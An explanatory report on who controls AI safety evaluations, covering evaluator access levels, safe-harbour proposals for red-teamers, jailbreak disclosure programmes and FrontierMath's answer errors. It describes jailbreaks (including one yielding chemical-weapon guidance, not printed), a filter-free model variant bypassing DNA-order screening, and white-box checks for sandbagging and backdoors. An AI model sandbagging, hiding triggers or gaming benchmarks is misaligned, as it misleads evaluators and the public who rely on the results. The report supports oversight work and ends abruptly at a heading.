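# Gatekeeping and Access in AI Safety Evaluation, Benchmarking and Red-Teaming

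## How AI systems are tested for safety, and who controls each step

Before a developer (a company that builds AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) releases a new model, its staff test what the model can do and how it misbehaves, and the developer publishes some of the results. Governments, customers and other researchers rely on these results because few of them can run the tests themselves. The developer also decides most of what outsiders may check. External evaluators, the people and organizations outside the developer who test its models or review its safety claims, usually work on terms the developer sets.

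An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for the correct doses of fifty common medicines and check each answer against the leaflet in the box. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws.

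Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to be sure test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, still considers such results some of the best evidence the industry has.

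### From a test to a public claim

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, illustrates how a developer arrives at a safety claim. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels under a company rulebook, the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI ran public and private benchmarks, added expert assessments and concluded that Astra had reached this level. It announced the conclusion in a short safety overview, which also described its stronger protections, and published a fuller account in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document in which a developer reports its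 tests at release. Six days later OpenAI revised the card's passages on alignment (whether the model acts as its makers intend) and added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Someone controls each of five decisions along that road:

1. Access to the model, meaning who can use it before release, in which version and for how long. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with Astra. SecureBio got four, according to NPR.
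2. Permission to test. An ordinary account gives access without necessarily giving this. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, note that researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats.
3. The choice of questions and scoring. For Astra's cyber rating, OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical" and also chose the tests.
4. Publication. A developer may hold a publication veto, which is a right to stop an evaluator from publishing, or a right of redaction, which is the removal of passages beforehand. Outsiders rarely see the contracts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.
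5. Acceptance, meaning whether regulators and other researchers treat the result as settled. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the safeguards of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, and that its own red-teaming campaigns confirmed the fix. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, could not properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported. Anyone who accepted the fix did so on OpenAI's word.

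The same decisions determine whether anyone corrects a mistake. An outsider who suspects one needs access and permission to find it. To demonstrate it, she needs the same questions and the same version of the model, which may no longer be available once the developer has updated it. She also has to be free to publish, and someone with the power to act has to believe her. A refusal at any step leaves the error in place. OpenAI could amend the Astra card within a week because it already had everything it needed to make the correction.

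### What each form of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model ranges from using the public product to examining the model's inner workings, and each level lets evaluators detect different errors.

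| Form of access | What the tester can do | Errors it can expose | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product only | Use the released version with its safeguards on | Failures that any user could meet | Abilities behind the safeguards, and any danger before release |
| Black-box, before release | Send inputs and read outputs | Obvious dangerous abilities, and ways round the safeguards | Rare behaviour, and backdoors (hidden triggers) |
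| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind an output, and retrain the model on chosen data | Rare outputs, and abilities that safety training has suppressed | Behaviour that shows only in the model's internal computations |
| White-box | Also read and alter those computations, and test the safety filters separately | Hidden behaviour, and deliberate underperformance | False claims about the company rather than the model |
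| Non-public information | Read about training, set-up, internal results and safeguards | Selective reporting, and gaps in the developer's own tests | Whether the information is true, unless the evaluator can check it |

A tester with black-box access sees only the model's answers and cannot try every possible prompt. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never seeing one. Grey-box access lets the tester read log-probabilities, which show how likely each next piece of text was, and use them to estimate how often a rare answer would occur without having to see one. It also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on data the tester chooses. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still have the relevant knowledge, and fine-tuning can bring it out.

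Black-box access varies considerably. A developer can supply a "helpful-only" version of a model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, or let evaluators read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Both help evaluators tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of a likely launch version of that OpenAI model and of a variant labelled "railfree". The railfree variant found a way past some systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, but the method would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to use in practice.

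White-box testers can read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and look for patterns associated with lying or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Charnock and colleagues expect this form of access to give the most accurate results. However, their evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They found no case of an external evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model, so the benefit for the most capable commercial systems is still a reasonable extrapolation.

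No amount of probing tells an evaluator what the developer already knows, which is where information comes in. Charnock and colleagues sort it into four kinds:

- training data, which hints at what dangerous knowledge the model may have picked up;
- the deployment set-up, such as the tools and standing instructions that the public version will have;
- internal evaluation methods and results;
- safety mitigations, down to the thresholds at which filters step in.

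The third kind can expose a misleading report. A developer that publishes only results with safeguards switched on makes its system look safer than it will be once somebody breaks them. Developers may disclose very little about this. OpenAI once attested to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit that evaluates advanced models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. The attestation had some value, but METR had to take it on trust.

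This scheme mostly leaves out staff decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to read governance records and interview staff as well, because some safety claims concern the organisation. Even a perfect test of the model would miss errors in who can bypass a safeguard, how managers decided on a release, or what employees do with a model that never reaches the public.

One form of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. Complete training records will not make a backdoor easy to find through prompts alone, and extensive internal reports are of little use to someone with three days to read them. Charnock and colleagues group the forms of access into three levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. Every level assumes at least 20 business days, which the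 EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

### What evaluators usually get

Most evaluators work near the bottom of that scale. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often had only black-box access, limited information that they often could not verify, and days rather than weeks to do the work. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another external evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic gave more access to UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which received several versions of the companies' safeguard classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests or answers) and details of the classifiers' design and known weaknesses. According to Brundage and colleagues, the wider field gets less than this, and most third-party assessments rely on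 public information and public products.

Both accounts should be read with some caution. Charnock and colleagues relied on public documents and acknowledge that actual access may differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, that stand to gain from wider access. Still, later evidence supports both accounts. SecureBio's four days with Astra would not meet even AL1. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. In the same month, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

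### AEF-1, the evaluators' own minimum

Evaluators set out the minimum operating conditions they think independent third-party evaluation needs in AEF-1, a voluntary standard issued by the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025. The standard can be used to assess any particular arrangement. Adan and colleagues summarise its core requirements as sufficient technical access, computing power, time, analytic autonomy and transparency about methods. Technical access means at least open-ended queries and ideally access to the model's internals. Evaluators need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and analytic autonomy gives them control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

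SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, explains in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* how it applies these conditions. It asks for models close to the release version and for versions without safety filters, and it discloses which ones it received. Developers see the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they may not redact results for being unfavourable. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

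The standard also covers funding. SecureBio accepts funding for some engagements, discloses it, and never lets payment depend on the findings. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it free access and usage credits. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

AEF-1 has two gaps. As Adan and colleagues point out, it applies to evaluators who already have access, so it doesn't help those the developer turned away. It also leaves the developer free to offer poor terms. SecureBio noted in its Astra disclosure that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days under the standard, and that it had received a fifth of that and had cut the scope of its work. Readers could see the shortfall, which is better than not disclosing it, but the developer still released the model on schedule.

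### Why developers limit access, and what could loosen the limits

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving access. Someone could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack. An attacker could use details of a safety filter to get round it, and transcripts of biological tests may contain information about specific pathogens. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. White-box access might let somebody reconstruct part of the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. Most of what the developer spent on the model went into producing them. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

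Developers' staff also have to supervise outside evaluators, and a long evaluation can delay a release. A model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators test a version the public never uses. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, accordingly describes outside assessments as a practice to use "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues, who want far deeper access, agree that many safety details are legitimately confidential. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work, expects rising security requirements to make access even harder.

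Critics reply that other industries routinely let outsiders examine secrets. An evaluator can use grey-box and some white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists further controls for deep access, such as company-managed laptops, personnel vetting, activity logs, non-disclosure agreements and limits on what can be taken off-site. Charnock and colleagues think such safeguards put AL2 "clearly within reach". They argue by analogy with other industries rather than from trials, so a developer's security team could fairly ask for more evidence. Controls can also go too far, since a developer that keeps the evaluator's notes has some control over what the evaluator can later prove.

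These reasons are strongest for restricting access to model weights, models without safeguards, and filter designs. They are much weaker for banning the publication of unfavourable results, because a narrow redaction would protect the same secrets.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. When they send benchmark questions through a developer's interface, the developer receives them in plain text, and if the questions leak into training data, later scores measure memorization. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a technical solution with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluator, the non-profit research institute AVERI, used unused reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons.

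AVERI and Google sent their material into a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The enclave first issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which each side checks before uploading anything. Code runs only after both sides have approved it, and the enclave then releases the results. AVERI never saw the model's weights, and the design kept the questions from Google.

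Google staff co-wrote the paper, and they and their co-authors acknowledge the weak points. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the model's code, because rewriting it in open components would have taken too much engineering. Google's own services sign and verify the fingerprint report, so even an evaluator who distrusts Google has to trust it at that step. AVERI also had only black-box access in the pilot, so it could grade the model's answers but could not examine the model's internals. The largest models will need clusters of such machines, but Trask and colleagues see the legal agreements and code review required for each run as the main bottleneck.

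## Researchers without an invitation and the safe harbour proposal

Many flaws in AI systems emerge only after release, when people outside the company experiment with the public product. Most have no contract with the developer and know nobody who works there. They use ordinary accounts under the same terms as other customers. In 2024 a group of researchers asked developers to promise a safe harbour, meaning that a company would not sue or suspend people who test its models in good faith and follow stated rules.

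### How rules against misuse catch safety testers

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as ask for weapon instructions or try to get round its safeguards (jailbreaking). Each customer accepts the terms of service on signing up, and these make a breach of the policy a breach of contract. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will give a teenager instructions for self-harm. She has to ask for them, probably in a dozen different ways. Her requests will look much like the ones the policy is meant to stop, and the developer cannot see why she made them.

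The developer can then close the researcher's account without going to court, and many companies' terms let them do so without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. She loses the study she was working on and any other work that depends on the same model.

A lawsuit is a more remote danger. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that security researchers had already faced legal trouble under both laws. Its closest example from AI was OpenAI's allegation that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to build its copyright case.

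The safe harbour paper reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney, but withholds most of the details to protect the people involved. The case it describes openly is that of Reid Southen, an artist who reported with the scientist Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Replacing the account was expensive because the company gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses. In its terms, the company told customers who knowingly infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen co-authored the safe harbour paper, so this is partly one side's account of a dispute.

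To learn how such terms affected other researchers, Longpre and colleagues relied on informal conversations with people in the field. Some had chosen milder topics, such as text attacks rather than shocking images, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download and test without an account, and on OpenAI's models, partly because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Longpre and colleagues admit that they heard only from people who had gone ahead with safety research. Their sample left out anyone the terms had scared off altogether, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem was.

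### Seven developers compared

Longpre and colleagues also read the public policies of seven developers. They checked whether each company gave access to more than a model's final answers, ran a programme for researchers, paid people for reporting flaws (a bug bounty) and offered legal protection. They then checked whether it explained how it enforced its rules, gave reasons to the users it blocked and heard appeals. The table shows their early 2024 findings on protection and enforcement.

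| Developer and system | Legal protection for testers | Explained its enforcement | Gave users reasons | Heard appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Security research and, from January 2024, academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | None | No | In part | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Security research only, with good faith at the company's sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
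| Inflection, Pi | None | No | In part | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Security and privacy flaws only, at the company's sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | No safe harbour, but stress tests allowed if the tester reported harmful outputs | No | No | No |

None of the seven offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI came closest, and it had added the words on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. It was still unclear which tests those words covered. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated research but got no reply.

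Some developers ran researcher access programmes, which offered approved applicants free credits or deeper access. Longpre and colleagues welcomed these but did not regard them as a substitute for a safe harbour, because the company still chose who got in. Applicants often never learned that they had been rejected, and researchers had the strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped. Understaffing may partly explain the lack of replies. But a company that picks its own testers can leave out its harshest critics, and everyone it leaves out remains subject to the ordinary terms.

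### What the proposal asks of developers

Under the legal half of the proposal, the company makes a written promise to researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It will not bring claims against them under section 1201, will treat their testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and will waive any terms of service that would forbid the testing. If someone else sues them, the company will make it known that they acted in good faith.

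In return, the researcher tests only the systems the policy covers, avoids harming users or disrupting the service, and deletes any private data she finds by accident. She reports flaws promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, since it could then withdraw the protection from anyone who embarrassed it. A researcher would have to be able to justify her conduct in court. The promise covers only civil claims, and no company can extend it to criminal law. Generating certain images is a crime in some countries whatever the purpose, and only governments can make exceptions.

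A promise not to sue would not have saved Southen's account. The technical half of the proposal therefore deals with suspension, and it comes in two versions. In one, developers let universities or non-profits approve researchers and give them access, and each institution answers for any misuse under its own access keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. The other version keeps approval inside the company and adds an appeal:

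1. Before testing, the researcher registers her name, institution, access key, timetable and the forbidden topics she plans to probe.
2. If the company's monitoring flags her account, staff look for a registration. If there isn't one, they can suspend the account as usual.
3. If there is one, they check whether she belongs to a recognised research institution, whether her requests match her plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules.
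4. If they still have doubts, they can suspend her, but they have to give her institution or supervisor the reason.
5. She can appeal, ideally to an impartial outsider who applies published criteria within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

### Would attackers claim to be researchers?

The legal promise doesn't protect malicious users who merely call themselves safety researchers. Longpre and colleagues make protection depend on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. This is a good approach, which they take from an earlier proposal for social media research. A criminal who extracts instructions for a weapon and keeps them has reported nothing, so the promise doesn't cover him. The threat of a breach-of-contract claim probably wasn't deterring him anyway.

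Suspension is different because it can stop harm while it is happening. If a model has already explained how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a careful review a month later won't help much. An attacker might register under a false identity or steal a real researcher's key. Longpre and colleagues expect institutional checks to rule out the vast majority of malicious users, but they had not tried the scheme and acknowledge that the trade-off needs more empirical study. A developer could reduce the risk by leaving its filters on for registered accounts, since the promise covers only penalties against the account holder.

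Stricter vetting also excludes more of the people the proposal was meant to help. A requirement to belong to a recognised research institution might well have excluded Southen, an artist. As a company adds checks, the scheme becomes more like an ordinary access programme, with the independent reviewer as the remaining difference.

The stakes on both sides have risen since 2024. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models. These reports are a reason to vet testers carefully, but they also suggest that attackers jailbreak models without a safe harbour, while the rules mainly deter people who would have reported what they found.

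### The Copyright Office turns down an exemption

Supporters of the idea also tried to change the law. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201, and security researchers already had one. A petition filed in 2023 asked for a similar exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics, including some who had proposed the safe harbour, argued in a letter supporting an exemption that the lack of clear protection was likely to deter good-faith work (HPC and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration also backed an exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

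The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who has the final say, adopted her recommendations in full. Perlmutter accepted that the trustworthiness of AI systems mattered, but she attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control over their own platforms, which section 1201 doesn't govern. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes the rule's statement that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns". Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a comment on the merits of the research.

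The petitioners lost, but the Office's reasoning helped them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office made clear that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. This legal threat was therefore smaller than many researchers had feared, and an exemption would not have helped with closed accounts. Perlmutter's reasoning fits the 2024 paper's view that legal protection alone isn't enough.

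The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act remained a worry. The Department of Justice had announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research, but testing for bias or toxic answers may not count as security research. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council made this point at an October 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, and called for laws that explicitly cover such risks.

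### One report for every affected developer

A researcher who is safe from suspension still has to tell the right people what she found. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others and can affect any business with a product built on those models. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the same workshop that software testers had set rules about whom to notify and when. When he found flaws in AI models, he mostly wrote a research paper and posted it online, according to Freedom to Tinker.

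In March 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains how it would work. Someone who finds a flaw fills in a standard form that names the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and identifies the policy it violates. Because a model may give a bad answer only some of the time, the form should also show how often it did so. The finder sends the form to a new body, a Disclosure Coordination Center, which works out who needs it. That could include the developers of several models, the services that host them, the developers of apps built on them and government agencies. The Center sets a period of secrecy to allow time for repairs, considers requests to extend it, and eventually informs the public.

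Nobody has set up such a centre, but some of the same researchers have built a tool that does part of its job. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, only three of which accepted anonymous reports. One OpenAI form had 7 fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues security threats, had 53. The researchers also found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors.

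FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the user to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the user fills in six required fields, adds any optional detail, and names the affected system. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests recipients. The user decides who gets the report and can also download it and send it independently.

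The tool could save considerable time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. But at its launch in July 2026, FLARE-AI was a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its makers tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also can't stop a recipient from suspending the sender, and the FLARE-AI paper still calls safe harbour protections essential.

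### What developers offered by 2026

In July 2023, leading developers promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by several of the safe harbour authors, judged that the developers had kept this promise unevenly. By then, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

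Since January 2026 companies have been able to adopt the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* from HackerOne (2026), a platform that runs bug bounties on their behalf. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from terms that would restrict it and promises not to take legal action over such research. This covers most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal, and a developer that has waived its terms also loses its usual ground for closing a researcher's account. But each developer has to adopt the statement itself, and the protection covers only research on that company's own systems, reported to it while its programme is running.

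The largest developers mostly treat jailbreaks separately from ordinary security bugs. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method.

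SpaceXAI takes reports by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, and attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies may avoid acknowledging such reports because they fear a written record would help someone sue them, though they don't show that this happened here.

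OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for some jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted applicants get free access to a test version that mirrors Anthropic's latest model and filters, so they don't have to risk their own accounts. They must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but may not reveal any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic alone decides whether a finding qualifies. OpenAI's biology bounty has a similar rule, under which "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

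Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, and sometimes for longer, because a method that one developer has blocked may still work on a rival's model. But the rival needs to hear about it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether these agreements let testers tell them. They want testers to be allowed to warn governments and other developers, and to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable period has passed. Full prompts and harmful outputs would stay secret. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, so he has an interest in looser rules. He reports that even with his contacts, companies dispute how serious a finding is and decide for themselves when to act on it.

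Anthropic has already accepted something close to these terms in one area. After a reported jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to its Claude Fable 5 model, the company opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in that model. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Biology may call for more caution, because nobody can recall published instructions for making a pathogen, whereas a software company can patch a flaw that a model exposes. Even there, researchers could redact only the instructions and publish the rest.

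## Correcting errors in FrontierMath and SWE-bench

A benchmark question may have a wrong answer in the key or leave out something the solver needs, which makes the score of every model that takes the test misleading. People can find such errors only if they can read the question and the answer. They have found many in both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that is almost entirely secret, and the public SWE-bench programming tests that developers usually report.

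### Why capability scores matter to safety claims

FrontierMath and SWE-bench measure skill rather than danger, but developers use skill to decide how much protection a model needs, as OpenAI does under its Preparedness Framework. If a faulty test marks correct answers as wrong, the developer may release the model with too little protection. If the model has memorized the answers, people who track AI progress may see a jump in ability that isn't real. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* acknowledged that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

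Programming benchmarks are more closely connected to safety than mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking progress in software engineering as an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, began to follow scores on one version of SWE-bench partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 essay by a former Mathematical Olympiad medallist who works at the European AI Office, is more doubtful about mathematics benchmarks. It says that they have no strong link to a particular danger and that developers can use them to improve their models.

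### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath, a math benchmark, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Each has a definite answer, such as a whole number, so software can check it. At launch, the models Epoch AI tested solved fewer than 2% of the problems. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%.

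The public learned only around the time of that announcement that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. The terms came out in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. OpenAI would get the statements of those 50 but not the solutions.
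- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores. It needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.
- Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch and received permission ahead of the o3 announcement.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known any of this. Most had believed their work would stay private and that only Epoch AI would use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the organization should have pushed harder to be open with them. The contract was only part of the problem, because it had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started work.

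OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Even if it kept that agreement, it could use its access to the questions to test each new version of a model and keep whatever changes raised the score. One FrontierMath contributor, commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, thought OpenAI was probably doing this at least indirectly, but gave no proof.

Epoch answered such suspicions by pointing to its held-out set, material it kept from OpenAI. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called Epoch's statements about this set muddled. One Epoch official had suggested that the set already existed, while Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that the team was still working on it. Romer also wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, but OpenAI was going to see the ones in this set. His objection was fair,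 because a company with the questions can pay mathematicians to work out the answers.

Epoch later withheld more of FrontierMath from OpenAI. By 2026 OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1 to 3 but the solutions to only 237, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch had added a fourth tier, of research-level problems, in 2025. OpenAI had 28 of that tier's 48 unpublished problems, with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 entirely.

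If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4, it solved only 25% of the problems OpenAI had, compared with 55% of those OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the unseen Tier 4 problems, solving 50% of them and 18% of the others.

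The Tier 4 results are decent evidence that OpenAI's models didn't benefit from the company's access, although the groups are small and may differ in difficulty. The result for Tiers 1 to 3 is less useful, because OpenAI had seen all of those questions.

Outsiders could not run such a comparison themselves. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that a smaller model, o3-mini, had solved 32% of FrontierMath, while Epoch measured 11%. In the discussion under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer attributed OpenAI's higher score to far longer reasoning time and perhaps a different harness (the software around a model during a test). He was fairly sure that nobody could get that score from the public version.

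### How the FrontierMath errors came to light

A held-out set helps show whether a model has seen the answers, but not whether the answers are right. Outsiders could check that only for the few sample problems that Epoch had published, and for months they apparently didn't. In March 2025, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that the first sample problem, which had been online for four months, contained a formula that made no sense. Spotting the mistake took five minutes. The problem's author thanked the writer, and Epoch fixed the formula. But the author thought it was too strong to call the whole problem "nonsense", since models seemed to have understood what he meant.

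Finding and correcting errors in the secret problems depended on Epoch and the people it chose to involve. Epoch's early reviews had suggested that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an account of the revision by the consultancy Digital Applied. While testing GPT-5.2, Epoch found mistakes in two Tier 4 problems and had to raise the scores of several models that had solved them. GPT-5.4 Pro exposed a different weakness when it solved a problem, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

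Epoch then used AI to review the whole benchmark. On 11 May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, it released a second version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the totals:

| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
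|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Whole benchmark | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch completed Tiers 1 to 3 in February 2025 and Tier 4 that June, according to a chronology on systems-analysis.ru. The errors therefore remained for more than 15 months in Tiers 1 to 3 and for nearly a year in Tier 4. Any errors present at the launch remained for about 19 months.

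Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. The old version had therefore understated what models could do. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems had errors. If each error caused the marking software to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. Digital Applied puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, but it combines figures from different sources and dates, so the size of the increase is only approximate.

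OpenAI had most of the solutions, so it was better placed than any other outsider to notice the errors. Epoch's changelog gives the number of problems Epoch changed, but not what was wrong with each or who noticed first. Publishing those details would have given away some of the problems. Readers have to trust Epoch that version 2 is right, as they did with version 1.

### SWE-bench Verified

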